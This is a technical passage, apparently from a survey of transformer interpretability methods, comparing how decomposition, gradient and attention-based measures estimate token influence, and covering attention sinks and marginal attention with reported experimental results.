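Attention rollout normally assumes that the residual connection contributes half, but its share in these models was much larger. Kobayashi and colleagues trace this to several causes. In BERT-base, the matrices that produce f(s) shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length. Much of the attention also goes to tokens with short vectors, such as the separator marker. The learned weights in layer normalization then reduce the attention output further relative to the residual. In BERT-tiny, the smallest model they tested, the matrices lengthened vectors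 instead, and the ratio was 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large.

A low ratio in each layer can still produce a lot of mixing across a model. If every layer of BERT-base replaced 18.8% of a token's vector and later layers restored none of the original, only about 8% of the original would remain after 12 layers. Lengths do not combine this simply, but the calculation shows why 18.8% is not an estimate for the whole model. The figures also may not hold for left-to-right models. BERT sees most words unmasked during training and, as the researchers point out, mostly has to reproduce them, which favours preserving each token's own vector.

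### ALTI

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced ALTI, which scores a source by how close its contribution lies to the output. They objected to using a contribution's length alone because contributions point in widely different directions, especially in early layers, so two equally long ones can affect the output differently. They also objected that some coordinates take extremely large values, and the usual Euclidean length squares them, which lets a few coordinates dominate the score.

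ALTI therefore measures length as the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, written |·|₁. If y is the output of the attention step and c(t, s) is the contribution after normalization, the score is

max( 0, |y|₁ − |y − c(t, s)|₁ )

Since y − c(t, s) is the output without the source's contribution, the score is how much the source lengthens the output. In the worked example, the output has length 0.66 + 1.1 = 1.76. Without B it would be 1.16, so B scores 0.60. A scores 0.06 and C scores 1.10. These scores equal the contribution lengths because no contribution in the example opposes the output. A source whose contribution does oppose the output scores less than that contribution's length, and one that shortens the output scores 0. ALTI then scales each row to add up to 1.

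The researchers used attention rollout to combine ALTI's maps across layers, then deleted the highest-scoring tokens from film-review sentences. The probability BERT gave its original answer fell by an average of 0.317, compared with 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout with plain attention weights. The drop was 0.300 for ALTI with Euclidean distance and 0.134 for contribution lengths, so most of the gain came from taking direction into account. These results are evidence about which tokens support a prediction, but they don't justify giving a zero share to sources that shorten the output, since these can change a representation just as much as sources that lengthen it.

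*Harmonic Circuit* (2026), a study of transformers that generate music, still uses this score. It removes each source's contribution from the receiving token's vector and measures how much the same kind of length falls, again with a minimum of 0.

### Carrying the split further through the model

After the attention step, each BERT layer applies a feed-forward step, another residual connection and another normalization. GlobEnc includes this residual connection and normalization but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward step. That step is non-linear, so its output for a sum of parts is not the sum of its outputs for each part.

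Modarressi and colleagues combined the layers with rollout and compared the results with gradient saliency, which scores tokens by how sensitive the prediction is to them. On film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.44 for contribution lengths alone and 0.73 with the first residual connection. Adding the first normalization, where the 2021 split stops, lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. An exact split of the attention step can therefore give poor results when combined across layers. Ferrando and colleagues found that the second normalization made almost no difference to ALTI, so measuring closeness to the output may avoid the problem. Gradient saliency only estimates importance, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than a test that changes the input.

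*DecompX* keeps the separate vectors through the whole model instead of reducing each one to a number after every layer. After the first layer, the vector at "she" in *Maria said she slept* is the sum of three parts, one each from "Maria", "said" and "she". When a later layer moves material from "she" to "slept", the three parts move separately, so the part from "Maria" is still attributed to "Maria". At every layer the parts add up to the actual representation, and their lengths show how much each input token influences it. *DecompX* also divides the constant vectors that the model adds among the tokens, giving more to parts that are long and aligned with the constant.

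For the feed-forward step, *DecompX* replaces the non-linear function with a straight line. If the function φ receives z at one coordinate, and zₛ is the part of z from source s, then the source gets

zₛ × φ(z)/z

Even when the tokens' shares add up to the whole output, they do not always predict what would happen without one of the tokens. One example is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If token A adds 3 and token B subtracts 2, the function's input and output are both 1, so A's share is 3 and B's is −2. If B subtracts 4 instead, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so both shares are 0. Those shares still add up to the output, but removing B would raise it from 0 to 3.

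Masking the tokens that each method scored highest in film reviews lowered BERT's confidence in its original answer by an average of 0.627 for *DecompX*, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc. *DecompX* also came first on three other tasks. Part of its lead has little to do with context mixing, because *DecompX* carries the split into the final classifier to show whether each token supports or opposes a given answer. Leaving out the classifier reduced its scores more than leaving out the feed-forward step did. But a version without the classifier, the feed-forward step or the constants still did better than GlobEnc, which supports keeping vectors rather than multiplying maps of single numbers.

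Oh and Schuler made a related split for left-to-right models in 2023. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, carried vectors through Llama and Qwen2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They treat the feed-forward step as a set of units and divide each unit's output among the tokens with a softmax:

share of s = exp(zₛ) ÷ Σ exp(zᵤ)

If A adds 3 and B subtracts 2, A gets 99% of the unit's output and B gets 1%. The shares are never negative, so B appears to have slightly supported an output that it reduced. A token with a part of 0 also gets a share, because exp(0) is 1. The parts add up exactly, as they do in *DecompX*, so completeness alone does not determine how to divide a non-linear step.

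In one test, they trained a classifier to detect untruthful content in the models' representations, then used *DePass* to find the input tokens that contributed most to that signal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.6% of one set of factual questions correctly, but 3.3% when the prompt also contained false information. Masking the tokens that *DePass* identified raised accuracy back to 59.2%. An earlier method, which masks tokens whose own representations look untruthful, reached 16.0% with the same number of masked tokens. *DePass* did better than the earlier method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and worse with both Qwen2 models on the other set, TruthfulQA.

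### Contributions that cancel

Suppose that in the worked example A's transformed value were (−1, 0) instead of (0.1, 0). A would then contribute (−0.6, 0), which cancels B's (0.6, 0), and the output at C would be (0, 1.1). By length, A and B each contribute 0.6. Silencing either one moves the output by a cosine distance of 0.12, but silencing both changes nothing. The context-mixing ratio is 0, and ALTI gives both tokens 0. All of these figures are correct, because the effect of one token depends on whether the other is present. A map with one number per pair of tokens cannot show this, so it helps to report the length of the combined contribution alongside the individual lengths.

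Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, keep the sign of each contribution. If o is the attention output at t, before the residual connection, their score is

( o · c(t, s) ) ÷ |o|²

The scores for one target add up to 1, and a negative score means that the source's contribution points against the output. In the original example, B gets 0.89, A gets 0.09 and C gets 0.02. If A's value were (−0.9, 0), B would get 2.65 and A would get −2.38, which shows that they nearly cancel. If A and B cancel exactly, both get 0, because their contributions are at right angles to the remaining output.

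To test the score, Cunningham and Cirone set the value vectors of high-scoring tokens to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Whatever share of tokens they removed, perplexity rose more when they chose the tokens by the absolute value of their score than by contribution length or attention weight. It rose least with attention weight, and taking direction into account improved the results more than taking length into account had. They excluded attention sinks and similar tokens from this comparison because removing those does a different kind of damage.

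The first token of a text, the usual attention sink, has short value vectors, which tended to point away from those of the other tokens. Shrinking them to zero in Llama-3.1-8B steadily raised perplexity, so this token's small contributions did help the model. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that these contributions offset material that builds up from many weak attention weights. The score covers only the computation up to the attention output, so it doesn't show how much of this effect remains after the residual connection and the feed-forward step.

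### Influence on where the model attends

All these splits use what Huang and Chan call fixed routing, which leaves out a source token's effect on the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) makes the same choice in a method for explaining predictions and describes it as a modelling assumption.

In the original example, A contributes almost nothing to C, even though it receives 60% of the attention. If the softmax left A out, the weights would rise to 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, and the output would change from (0.66, 1.1) to (1.5, 1.25). The cosine distance between these outputs is 0.056, about 66 times the distance after silencing A's value alone. Leaving B out of the softmax gives a distance of 0.106, slightly less than silencing B's value alone. By this measure, B's influence is about twice A's, rather than 137 times.

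A token can also affect attention indirectly, by changing the representations from which later layers compute their queries and keys. *DecompX* and *DePass* track a token's contribution through every layer but do not credit the token for this effect on attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that does, AttnLRP. It works backwards from a prediction. Wherever an attention weight multiplies a value, it assigns half of the credit to each, then passes the attention weight's half back to the queries and keys. This equal split is a fixed rule and does not measure how much the output would change if the attention weights were different.

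## Using gradients to estimate influence

The decompositions above hold the attention weights fixed, so they miss a source token's effect on where the model attends. A derivative includes that effect because it measures how fast a target's representation changes as the source's embedding changes, through every route between them. Calculating it does not require altering the text. The usual method is a backward pass from a chosen output through the network to the input embeddings.

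### The Jacobian block

For a source s and a target t, the derivatives form a table called a Jacobian block:

J(t, s) = ∂h(t) / ∂x(s)

x(s) is the source's input embedding, and h(t) is the target's representation after a chosen layer. Each entry of the block J(t, s) is the change in one coordinate of h(t) per unit change in one coordinate of x(s). In BERT-base, both vectors have 768 coordinates, so a block has 589,824 entries. If the embedding changes by a small vector δ, the representation changes by approximately J(t, s) δ.

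An influence map summarizes each block J as one number, usually the Frobenius norm |J|, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Maiorca and colleagues define their influence scores this way, but with the logits in place of the representation. If the change δ is very small, with length ε and a random direction, the average squared shift in the target is ε²|J|²/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the embedding.

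Replacing "Maria" with "Anna" moves the source embedding in one particular direction, so the gradient norm can overstate the effect of the replacement. Suppose a target shifts by 10 for each unit of change in the first coordinate of the source embedding and by 0.1 for each unit in the second. The norm is about 10, but a replacement that changes only the second coordinate shifts the target by just 0.1 per unit.

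Replacing a token also moves its embedding a long way, and the block changes as the embedding moves. Maiorca and colleagues moved single embeddings slightly in random directions and compared the relative change in the block with the relative size of the step. The ratio was around one in every model, and lower in larger models. A 1% step therefore changes the block by about 1%, so the linear estimate is reasonable for small steps. But if two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the step from one to the other is 141% of that length, and the original block may predict the effect of such a large step poorly. Jin and colleagues accordingly used token replacement as their main measure of influence and gradient-based sensitivity only as a secondary one.

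### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, applied this idea to BERT's internal representations. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, has four steps:

1. Run the model and choose a target token and a layer.
2. Compute the Jacobian block from every input embedding to the target's representation at that layer.
3. Take the norm of each block.
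4. Divide each norm by the sum of all of them, so that the shares add up to 1.

They used 408 pairs of sentences, averaging 58 tokens per pair, and BERT-base without fine-tuning.

| After layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens with a different token as largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

In the first three layers, a token's own input was always the largest contributor. From the fourth layer on, another token contributed more in a growing minority of cases. The token's own share in the final layer, 10.7%, is still about six times what it would be if 58 tokens contributed equally.

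The first-layer figure does not mean that 69.4% of the vector came from context. Kobayashi and colleagues put the context's share at 18.8% for an average attention step. One likely reason for the gap is that Hidden Token Attribution adds up the norms of separate blocks. Suppose the token's own block has a norm of 1 and each of 57 other blocks has a norm of 0.04. The other norms add up to 2.28, so the context's share is 2.28 ÷ 3.28, or 70%. But if the 57 blocks are unrelated to one another, their combined norm is 0.04 × √57 = 0.30, and the context's share is 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or 23%.

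A token can also remain identifiable when its share is small. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to predict input embeddings from last-layer representations. For 93% of tokens, the embedding in the same text that was nearest to the prediction was the correct one.

The shares differed by word type. After the first layer, the median share from a token's own input was below 35% for most types, but over 40% for the marker at the start of the text. The marker's share fell sharply at layer 4. At the same layer, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs began to keep more of their own input than determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and possessives, and this broad division lasted through layer 12. In one example, the verb "fit" drew mainly on its neighbours in the early layers, then on its object, "strategy", and on the matching verb in the second sentence.

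These results describe sensitivity in one 2018 model, and Brunner and colleagues did not compare them with the effects of replacing tokens. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) later checked the method inside single attention heads, where it agreed closely with the attention weights. That check supports the calculation for one attention step but provides little evidence about the effects of large changes to the input.

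### Jacobian Scopes

A complete block takes one backward pass per coordinate of the target, or 768 in BERT-base. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, avoid this by choosing one direction v in advance and measuring only the change along it. If y is the representation at the last position, after the final layer and normalization, the score of source s is

influence of s = | vᵀ J(s) |, where J(s) = ∂y / ∂x(s)

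One backward pass from the scalar v·y gives this score for every source. If a source's embedding changes by a small distance ε, y can shift along v by up to ε times the score. A source that moves y only at right angles to v scores zero, however far it moves y.

The three variants differ only in v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the vector that turns y into the logit of a chosen word. It measures how sensitive that logit is to each source.
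- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole predicted distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself, so it measures changes in the length of y. Lengthening y scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident.

For Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues calculate the matrix F = Mᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)M, where M maps y to logits and p contains the predicted probabilities. They use the direction given by the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. In Llama-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity to y. Using 256 directions instead of one improved ablation test results only marginally.

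Semantic Scope traced Llama's prediction of "liberal" mainly to "Columbia" earlier in the text, and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". When Llama translated Dante, Fisher Scope linked "world" to the Italian "mondo", but it attributed influence to several source words where the phrase had no word-for-word equivalent. On a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope picked out earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. The attributions in these examples are plausible, but they could still be wrong.

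Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the scores on six models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. One dataset, LAMBADA, contains stories whose last word depends on distant context, and the other contains German sentences with English translations. The table gives the average fall for three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

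| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. In Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients did better on translation, and one other comparison was inconclusive. Most of the leads were small, and comparing the best of three Scopes with the best of two older methods slightly favours the Scopes. More importantly, all the gradient methods did far better than chance, which shows that sensitivity to tiny changes helps predict the effect of removing tokens. The test covers only predictions at the last position, so it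 doesn't show how well gradients rank influence on representations elsewhere in the text.

### Gradient length or gradient times input

Semantic Scope uses the length of the gradient, while many other methods multiply the gradient by the embedding. If they use a dot product, the result, x(s)·∂f/∂x(s), is a linear estimate of how much an output f would fall if the source token's embedding shrank to zero. Its sign can separate tokens that support a prediction from tokens that oppose it. The gradient's length has no sign and doesn't depend on choosing a particular change to the embedding. Brunner and colleagues chose length because they wanted to measure the amount of influence on a representation, which has no answer for tokens to support or oppose.

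The tests do not show which is better. Liu and colleagues used a version of gradient times input that multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and then takes the length of the result. Semantic Scope beat it in six of their 12 combinations and lost in the other six. Maiorca and colleagues compared influence scores across 16 models and found that gradient length agreed better with the consensus of the other models (a correlation of 0.77, against 0.66 for gradient times input). This agreement suggests that gradient length is more stable, but a biased score can also be consistent across models.

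### Saturation and interacting tokens

A token can have a large influence even when its gradient is close to zero. Suppose a head can read two tokens and gives the first a weight of 0.999, because its score before the softmax is 6.9 higher. The slope of the weight with respect to that score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Based on this slope, lowering the score by 6.9 would reduce the weight by about 0.007. The weight would actually fall to 0.5, a change about 70 times as large. The estimate is too small because the softmax is saturated, meaning it is nearly flat at the current score but gets steeper as the score falls toward the other token's.

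Saturation hides only part of the token's influence, because the Jacobian block also includes the path through the value vector. That path's contribution is proportional to the attention weight, so it remains strong when the weight is 0.999.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a related problem that they call attention self-repair. If aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and gⱼ is the change in the output per unit of that weight, the gradient with respect to the token's score before the softmax is

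aⱼ Σ aₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), with the sum running over the other tokens k

If two tokens share nearly all the attention and have the same value vector, the gradients for both attention scores are close to zero. Lowering one score shifts attention to the other token, so the output changes only when both scores fall. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested. A test that lowers one score at a time also misses this joint influence, so the gradients are wrong only as a measure of what the tokens do together.

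Gradients can also overestimate an effect. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a query and a key both depend on an input of 3. The query is 4 × 3 = 12, the key is 5 × 3 = 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

The GIM method changes the backward pass by flattening the softmax, treating the scaling in layer normalization as constant, and halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69 on a standard test of how much confidence the model loses when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, compared with 0.18 for gradient times input.

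*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) cites Edin and colleagues for the explanation that gradients fail in language models because the softmax saturates. But their results suggest that the other two problems matter more. Across five models and six datasets, the score fell by an average of 0.01 when they left out the change to the softmax, 0.12 when they left out the change to layer normalization, and 0.30 when they left out the halving.

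### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients keeps the ordinary derivative but averages it over a series of inputs. It starts from a baseline x′, often a vector of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real embedding x:

score = (x − x′) · average of ∂f/∂x along the line from x′ to x

Averaging gradients along a path corrects both numerical examples above. Averaging the slope of the softmax as the difference in scores rises from 0 to 6.9 gives the full change in weight, 0.499. Averaging the gradient of the product gives 180 instead of 360. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses this technique to explain individual attention weights. It scales all of a head's scores up from zero in 64 steps, so the path starts with evenly spread attention and ends with the model's actual weights.

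The path causes more problems for whole texts. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients near the all-zero baseline, where the input resembles nothing in the training data, were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. These gradients dominated the average, and "Columbia" no longer stood out as the source of "liberal". Starting from another text would avoid the all-zero input, but the score would then depend on the text chosen.

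The evidence on path averaging is mixed. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses gradients to find tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In tests by Edin and colleagues, integrated gradients roughly matched GIM on most datasets in Gemma-2 2B but scored close to zero on five of six datasets in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A good result in one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work in another.

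### Cost compared with interventions

Gradients take little computation when there is only one target. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. At that ratio, scoring the influence of all 500 tokens of a text on one direction at the last position takes about as long as 1.4 forward passes, while changing each token in turn takes 501. Integrated gradients with 20 steps takes about 20 times as long as a single gradient, still far less than 501 forward passes.

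Gradients lose this advantage when the goal is a complete map of influence. One forward pass with a changed token shows the change's effect on every target at every layer, while one backward pass covers only a single direction at a single target and layer. Computing exact blocks for 500 targets in one layer of BERT-base would take 384,000 backward passes.

Random directions reduce this computation. If the entries of v are independently +1 or −1, the average of |vᵀJ|² equals the squared Frobenius norm of J, so a few random directions are enough to estimate it. In one experiment, Maiorca and colleagues used eight directions at each of 128 sampled positions in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. With one backward pass per direction and position, this takes 1,024 backward passes and covers a sixteenth of the targets in a 2,048-token text. Changing each token in turn would take 2,049 forward passes but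 cover all the targets.

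## Whether attention weights show influence

Researchers often use attention weights to measure influence between tokens because the model computes them anyway, whereas interventions and gradients both need extra passes through the model.

The argument for treating attention weights as a measure of influence is that, in the attention formula, a source token with zero weight contributes nothing through a head, and doubling its weight doubles its contribution. The argument against is that the token's effect also depends on the length of its value vector, cancellation between contributions, the residual connection and the feed-forward step. In later layers, a high weight on a position also does not necessarily mean that the word there is influential, because the vector at that position already contains information from other tokens.

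### The 2019 debate

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. Their models were not transformers. The main one used a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) that read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

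Their first experiment compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by the size of the gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and by the change in the prediction when a word was left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also tested a simpler model without the recurrent network, in which each vector held information only about its own word. The table gives average correlations for five of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differed.

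| Task | Gradients, recurrent model | Leaving words out, recurrent model | Gradients, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Questions needing two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

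Attention weights agreed much better with gradients in the simpler model than in the recurrent network. A likely reason is that the recurrent network had already mixed information between words before attention was applied, so a high weight on one position could reflect information from its neighbours. The same problem affects every transformer layer after the first.

The second experiment changed the weights and left the word vectors alone. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for the question-answering tasks). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. They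 argued that if both sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be the explanation for it. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but disputed the second experiment. A trained model computes its weights from the text, and finding other weights separately for each text does not show that any model would produce them. The search was also loosely constrained. A film review in this dataset averages 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so requiring the weights to add up to 1 and the output to stay the same still leaves 177 independent ways to vary the weights, provided none is negative.

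They also trained models with equal attention weights on every word to check whether the tasks needed attention. On the two news tasks, this lowered F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) by less than 0.01, so altering the weights there could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

To make the search fairer, they trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining tasks, with F1 within 0.01 of the originals'. But when the researchers fixed the attention weights from various models in a simple network that processed each word separately, the weights from the newly trained models were usually much less useful. The table gives that network's F1.

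| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

A different model could use the original weights, so they contained real information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives a believable reason for a prediction, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached it. They argue that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but accept that researchers should be cautious about treating it as faithful, because other models can make similar predictions with different attention weights.

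Both papers studied predictions, so their findings apply only partly to influence on representations. Two very different averages of word vectors can give the same yes-or-no prediction, so the alternative weights may have changed the representation a great deal. The weak correlations between attention weights and the effects of leaving words out are more relevant, and later results on transformers also suggest that attention weights are a poor measure of influence. In the BERT tests of Value Zeroing, raw attention weights identified the cue word worse than random scores did. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a given word, attention hardly differed between successes and failures. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it,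 and "Do not" received 0.006 both times. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the clearest cases of high attention with little content. In many models, the first token is a special marker for the start of the text, and this marker becomes the sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave this marker an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

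The softmax helps explain why sinks form. It makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token has anything useful for the target, but the head can still add almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Of the tokens in their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

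Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined how the first token gets such high weights. A score before the softmax depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them:

q·k = |q| |k| cos θ

In Llama 3 8B, the first token gets high attention scores even though its key vector is short, because the key points in nearly the same direction as most later queries. A head is counted as having a sink if it gives the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. Which word comes first matters little, since 99% of heads had sinks on ordinary text and 91% had them on random tokens. The sinks disappeared when the text was a single token repeated, because the model then computes the same representation at every position and the attention spreads out.

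Gu and colleagues also trained models with up to a billion parameters that computed each attention weight separately with a sigmoid function, so the weights did not have to add up to 1. These models did not form sinks. A smaller change, Softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can add up to less than 1. It reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The extra term in gpt-oss's softmax works similarly. Attention totals from models with different versions of the softmax are therefore not directly comparable.

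Removing a sink can badly disrupt a head's output even though the sink's value vector is short. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.8 and the other tokens 0.2 in total, and that after the output projection the sink's vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.04, and the other tokens together contribute at most 0.2. Setting the sink's value vector to zero changes the update by only 0.04. Removing the sink from the softmax makes the other weights five times as large, so their combined contribution can grow from 0.2 to 1.

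This extra mixing accumulates across layers. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text from "greatest" to "best" and tracked the change through Gemma 7B. It spread much further into the other tokens' representations when they removed the start marker. They argue that sinks exist to prevent over-mixing, which would make the representations of different tokens too similar. In support, they trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths.

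The effect of removing the start marker depends on how the model was trained. In one model that had always seen the marker during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900), and the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero. In a model trained without a fixed marker, leaving it out raised the loss by only 0.01, because the first ordinary token served as the sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term "attention sink", also found that a sink's content hardly matters. When models kept only the most recent tokens in memory, perplexity rose sharply once the first tokens dropped out. Restoring the first four tokens brought it back down, and replacing them with four line breaks worked about as well.

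Cunningham and Cirone's experiment on Llama showed that a sink's value vector can matter despite being short. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process several kinds of media, describes the sink's value vector as a shared bias added to every token's output. In these models, suppressing the largest coordinate of the sink's key moved attention to other tokens but worsened performance.

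An attention sink's influence therefore depends on the intervention used to measure it. Zeroing the sink's value vector usually has a small effect, while removing the token from the softmax can have a very large one. The attention weight doesn't directly measure either effect. It reflects how much attention other tokens would gain if the sink were removed, but not what those tokens would contribute.

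### Marginal attention and marginal influence

Most of these objections concern individual weights. Maiorca and colleagues asked whether attention becomes more informative when one averages it over all targets and heads. Their marginal attention of head h to source s, in the notation used above, is

mₕ(s) = (1/n) Σ aₕ(t, s) |fₕ(s)|, with the sum running over the n targets t

Here |fₕ(s)| is the length of the source's value vector after the output projection. Adding up mₕ(s) over the heads and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the per-token marginal attention, a column total of the attention map weighted by value length. The unweighted version replaces |fₕ(s)| with 1.

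They computed these profiles for 67 models, from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents from 17 kinds of text. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers assigned each token's score to its characters. They then ranked the scores, removed the average effect of position and compared the rankings.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One model and the average of the other 66 | 0.87 |
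| Any two models | 0.76 |
| A model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| Two models from different developers, with different training data | 0.76 |
| One model and the others' average on a different document | 0.02 |

Most of the agreement is therefore specific to the document. Removing punctuation and spaces raised the correlation slightly, so they don't explain the agreement either. Differences in training still matter somewhat. Ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in random seed each had a correlation of about 0.94 with the average of the other nine.

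Agreement between models does not show that attention measures influence, since they could all share the same bias. Maiorca and colleagues therefore also computed each token's marginal influence from the Jacobian blocks J(t, s), with the logits as the output:

j(s) = Σ |J(t, s)| ÷ the same sum over all sources, with t running from s to the end of the text

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, marginal attention is a useful but far from exact guide to marginal influence. Across 85 documents, the correlation between them was 0.635 with value weighting and 0.534 without it. If the scores were normally distributed, the two measures would agree on which of two tokens ranks higher about 73% of the time with value weighting and 69% without it, compared with 50% by chance. These results come from one small model, and noise in the random-direction estimate of the Jacobian may have lowered the correlations.

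### Why the two measures agree

The researchers explain the agreement by considering a single attention layer with its weights held fixed. If Mₕ is the product of head h's value matrix and output projection, then fₕ(s) = x(s) Mₕ, and the head's part of the Jacobian block is

Jₕ(t, s) = aₕ(t, s) Mₕ

Applying this to the source's own vector x(s) gives a vector of length aₕ(t, s) |fₕ(s)|, which is the term that marginal attention adds up. Marginal influence differs from marginal attention because it covers every direction in which the source could change, not only the direction of x(s), and because it adds the heads' blocks before measuring their size.

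As in Hidden Token Attribution, the sizes of separate blocks can add up to much more than the size of the combined block, so it matters whether sizes are measured before or after the blocks are combined. Maiorca and colleagues found that the heads' blocks were nearly perpendicular. In four trained models, the combined size was at most 17% below the value for exactly perpendicular heads. Both orders ranked tokens almost identically.

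The argument is weaker when it covers several layers. It keeps the direct route from source to target in each layer and drops routes through other tokens, on the assumption that attention along those routes is fairly even. The researchers point out that a causal mask makes perfectly even attention impossible. The derivation is therefore a reason to expect some agreement, but it can't be used to predict how much.

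They also proved a theorem about why different models should have similar marginal influence. It makes three assumptions about each model:

- Its Jacobian does not change too quickly as the input changes.
- Each prediction depends to some extent on the most recent token.
- The effect of earlier tokens fades towards zero with distance.

If the logits of two such models differ by at most δ, including after small changes to any one embedding, then their marginal influence profiles differ by at most ε in total. The bound ε does not depend on the length of the text and shrinks to zero as δ and the curvature of the models do. In one dimension, for example, if two curves are never more than δ apart over a distance R, their average slopes over that distance differ by at most 2δ/R. If the curves are also nearly straight, their slopes at any point must be similar too.

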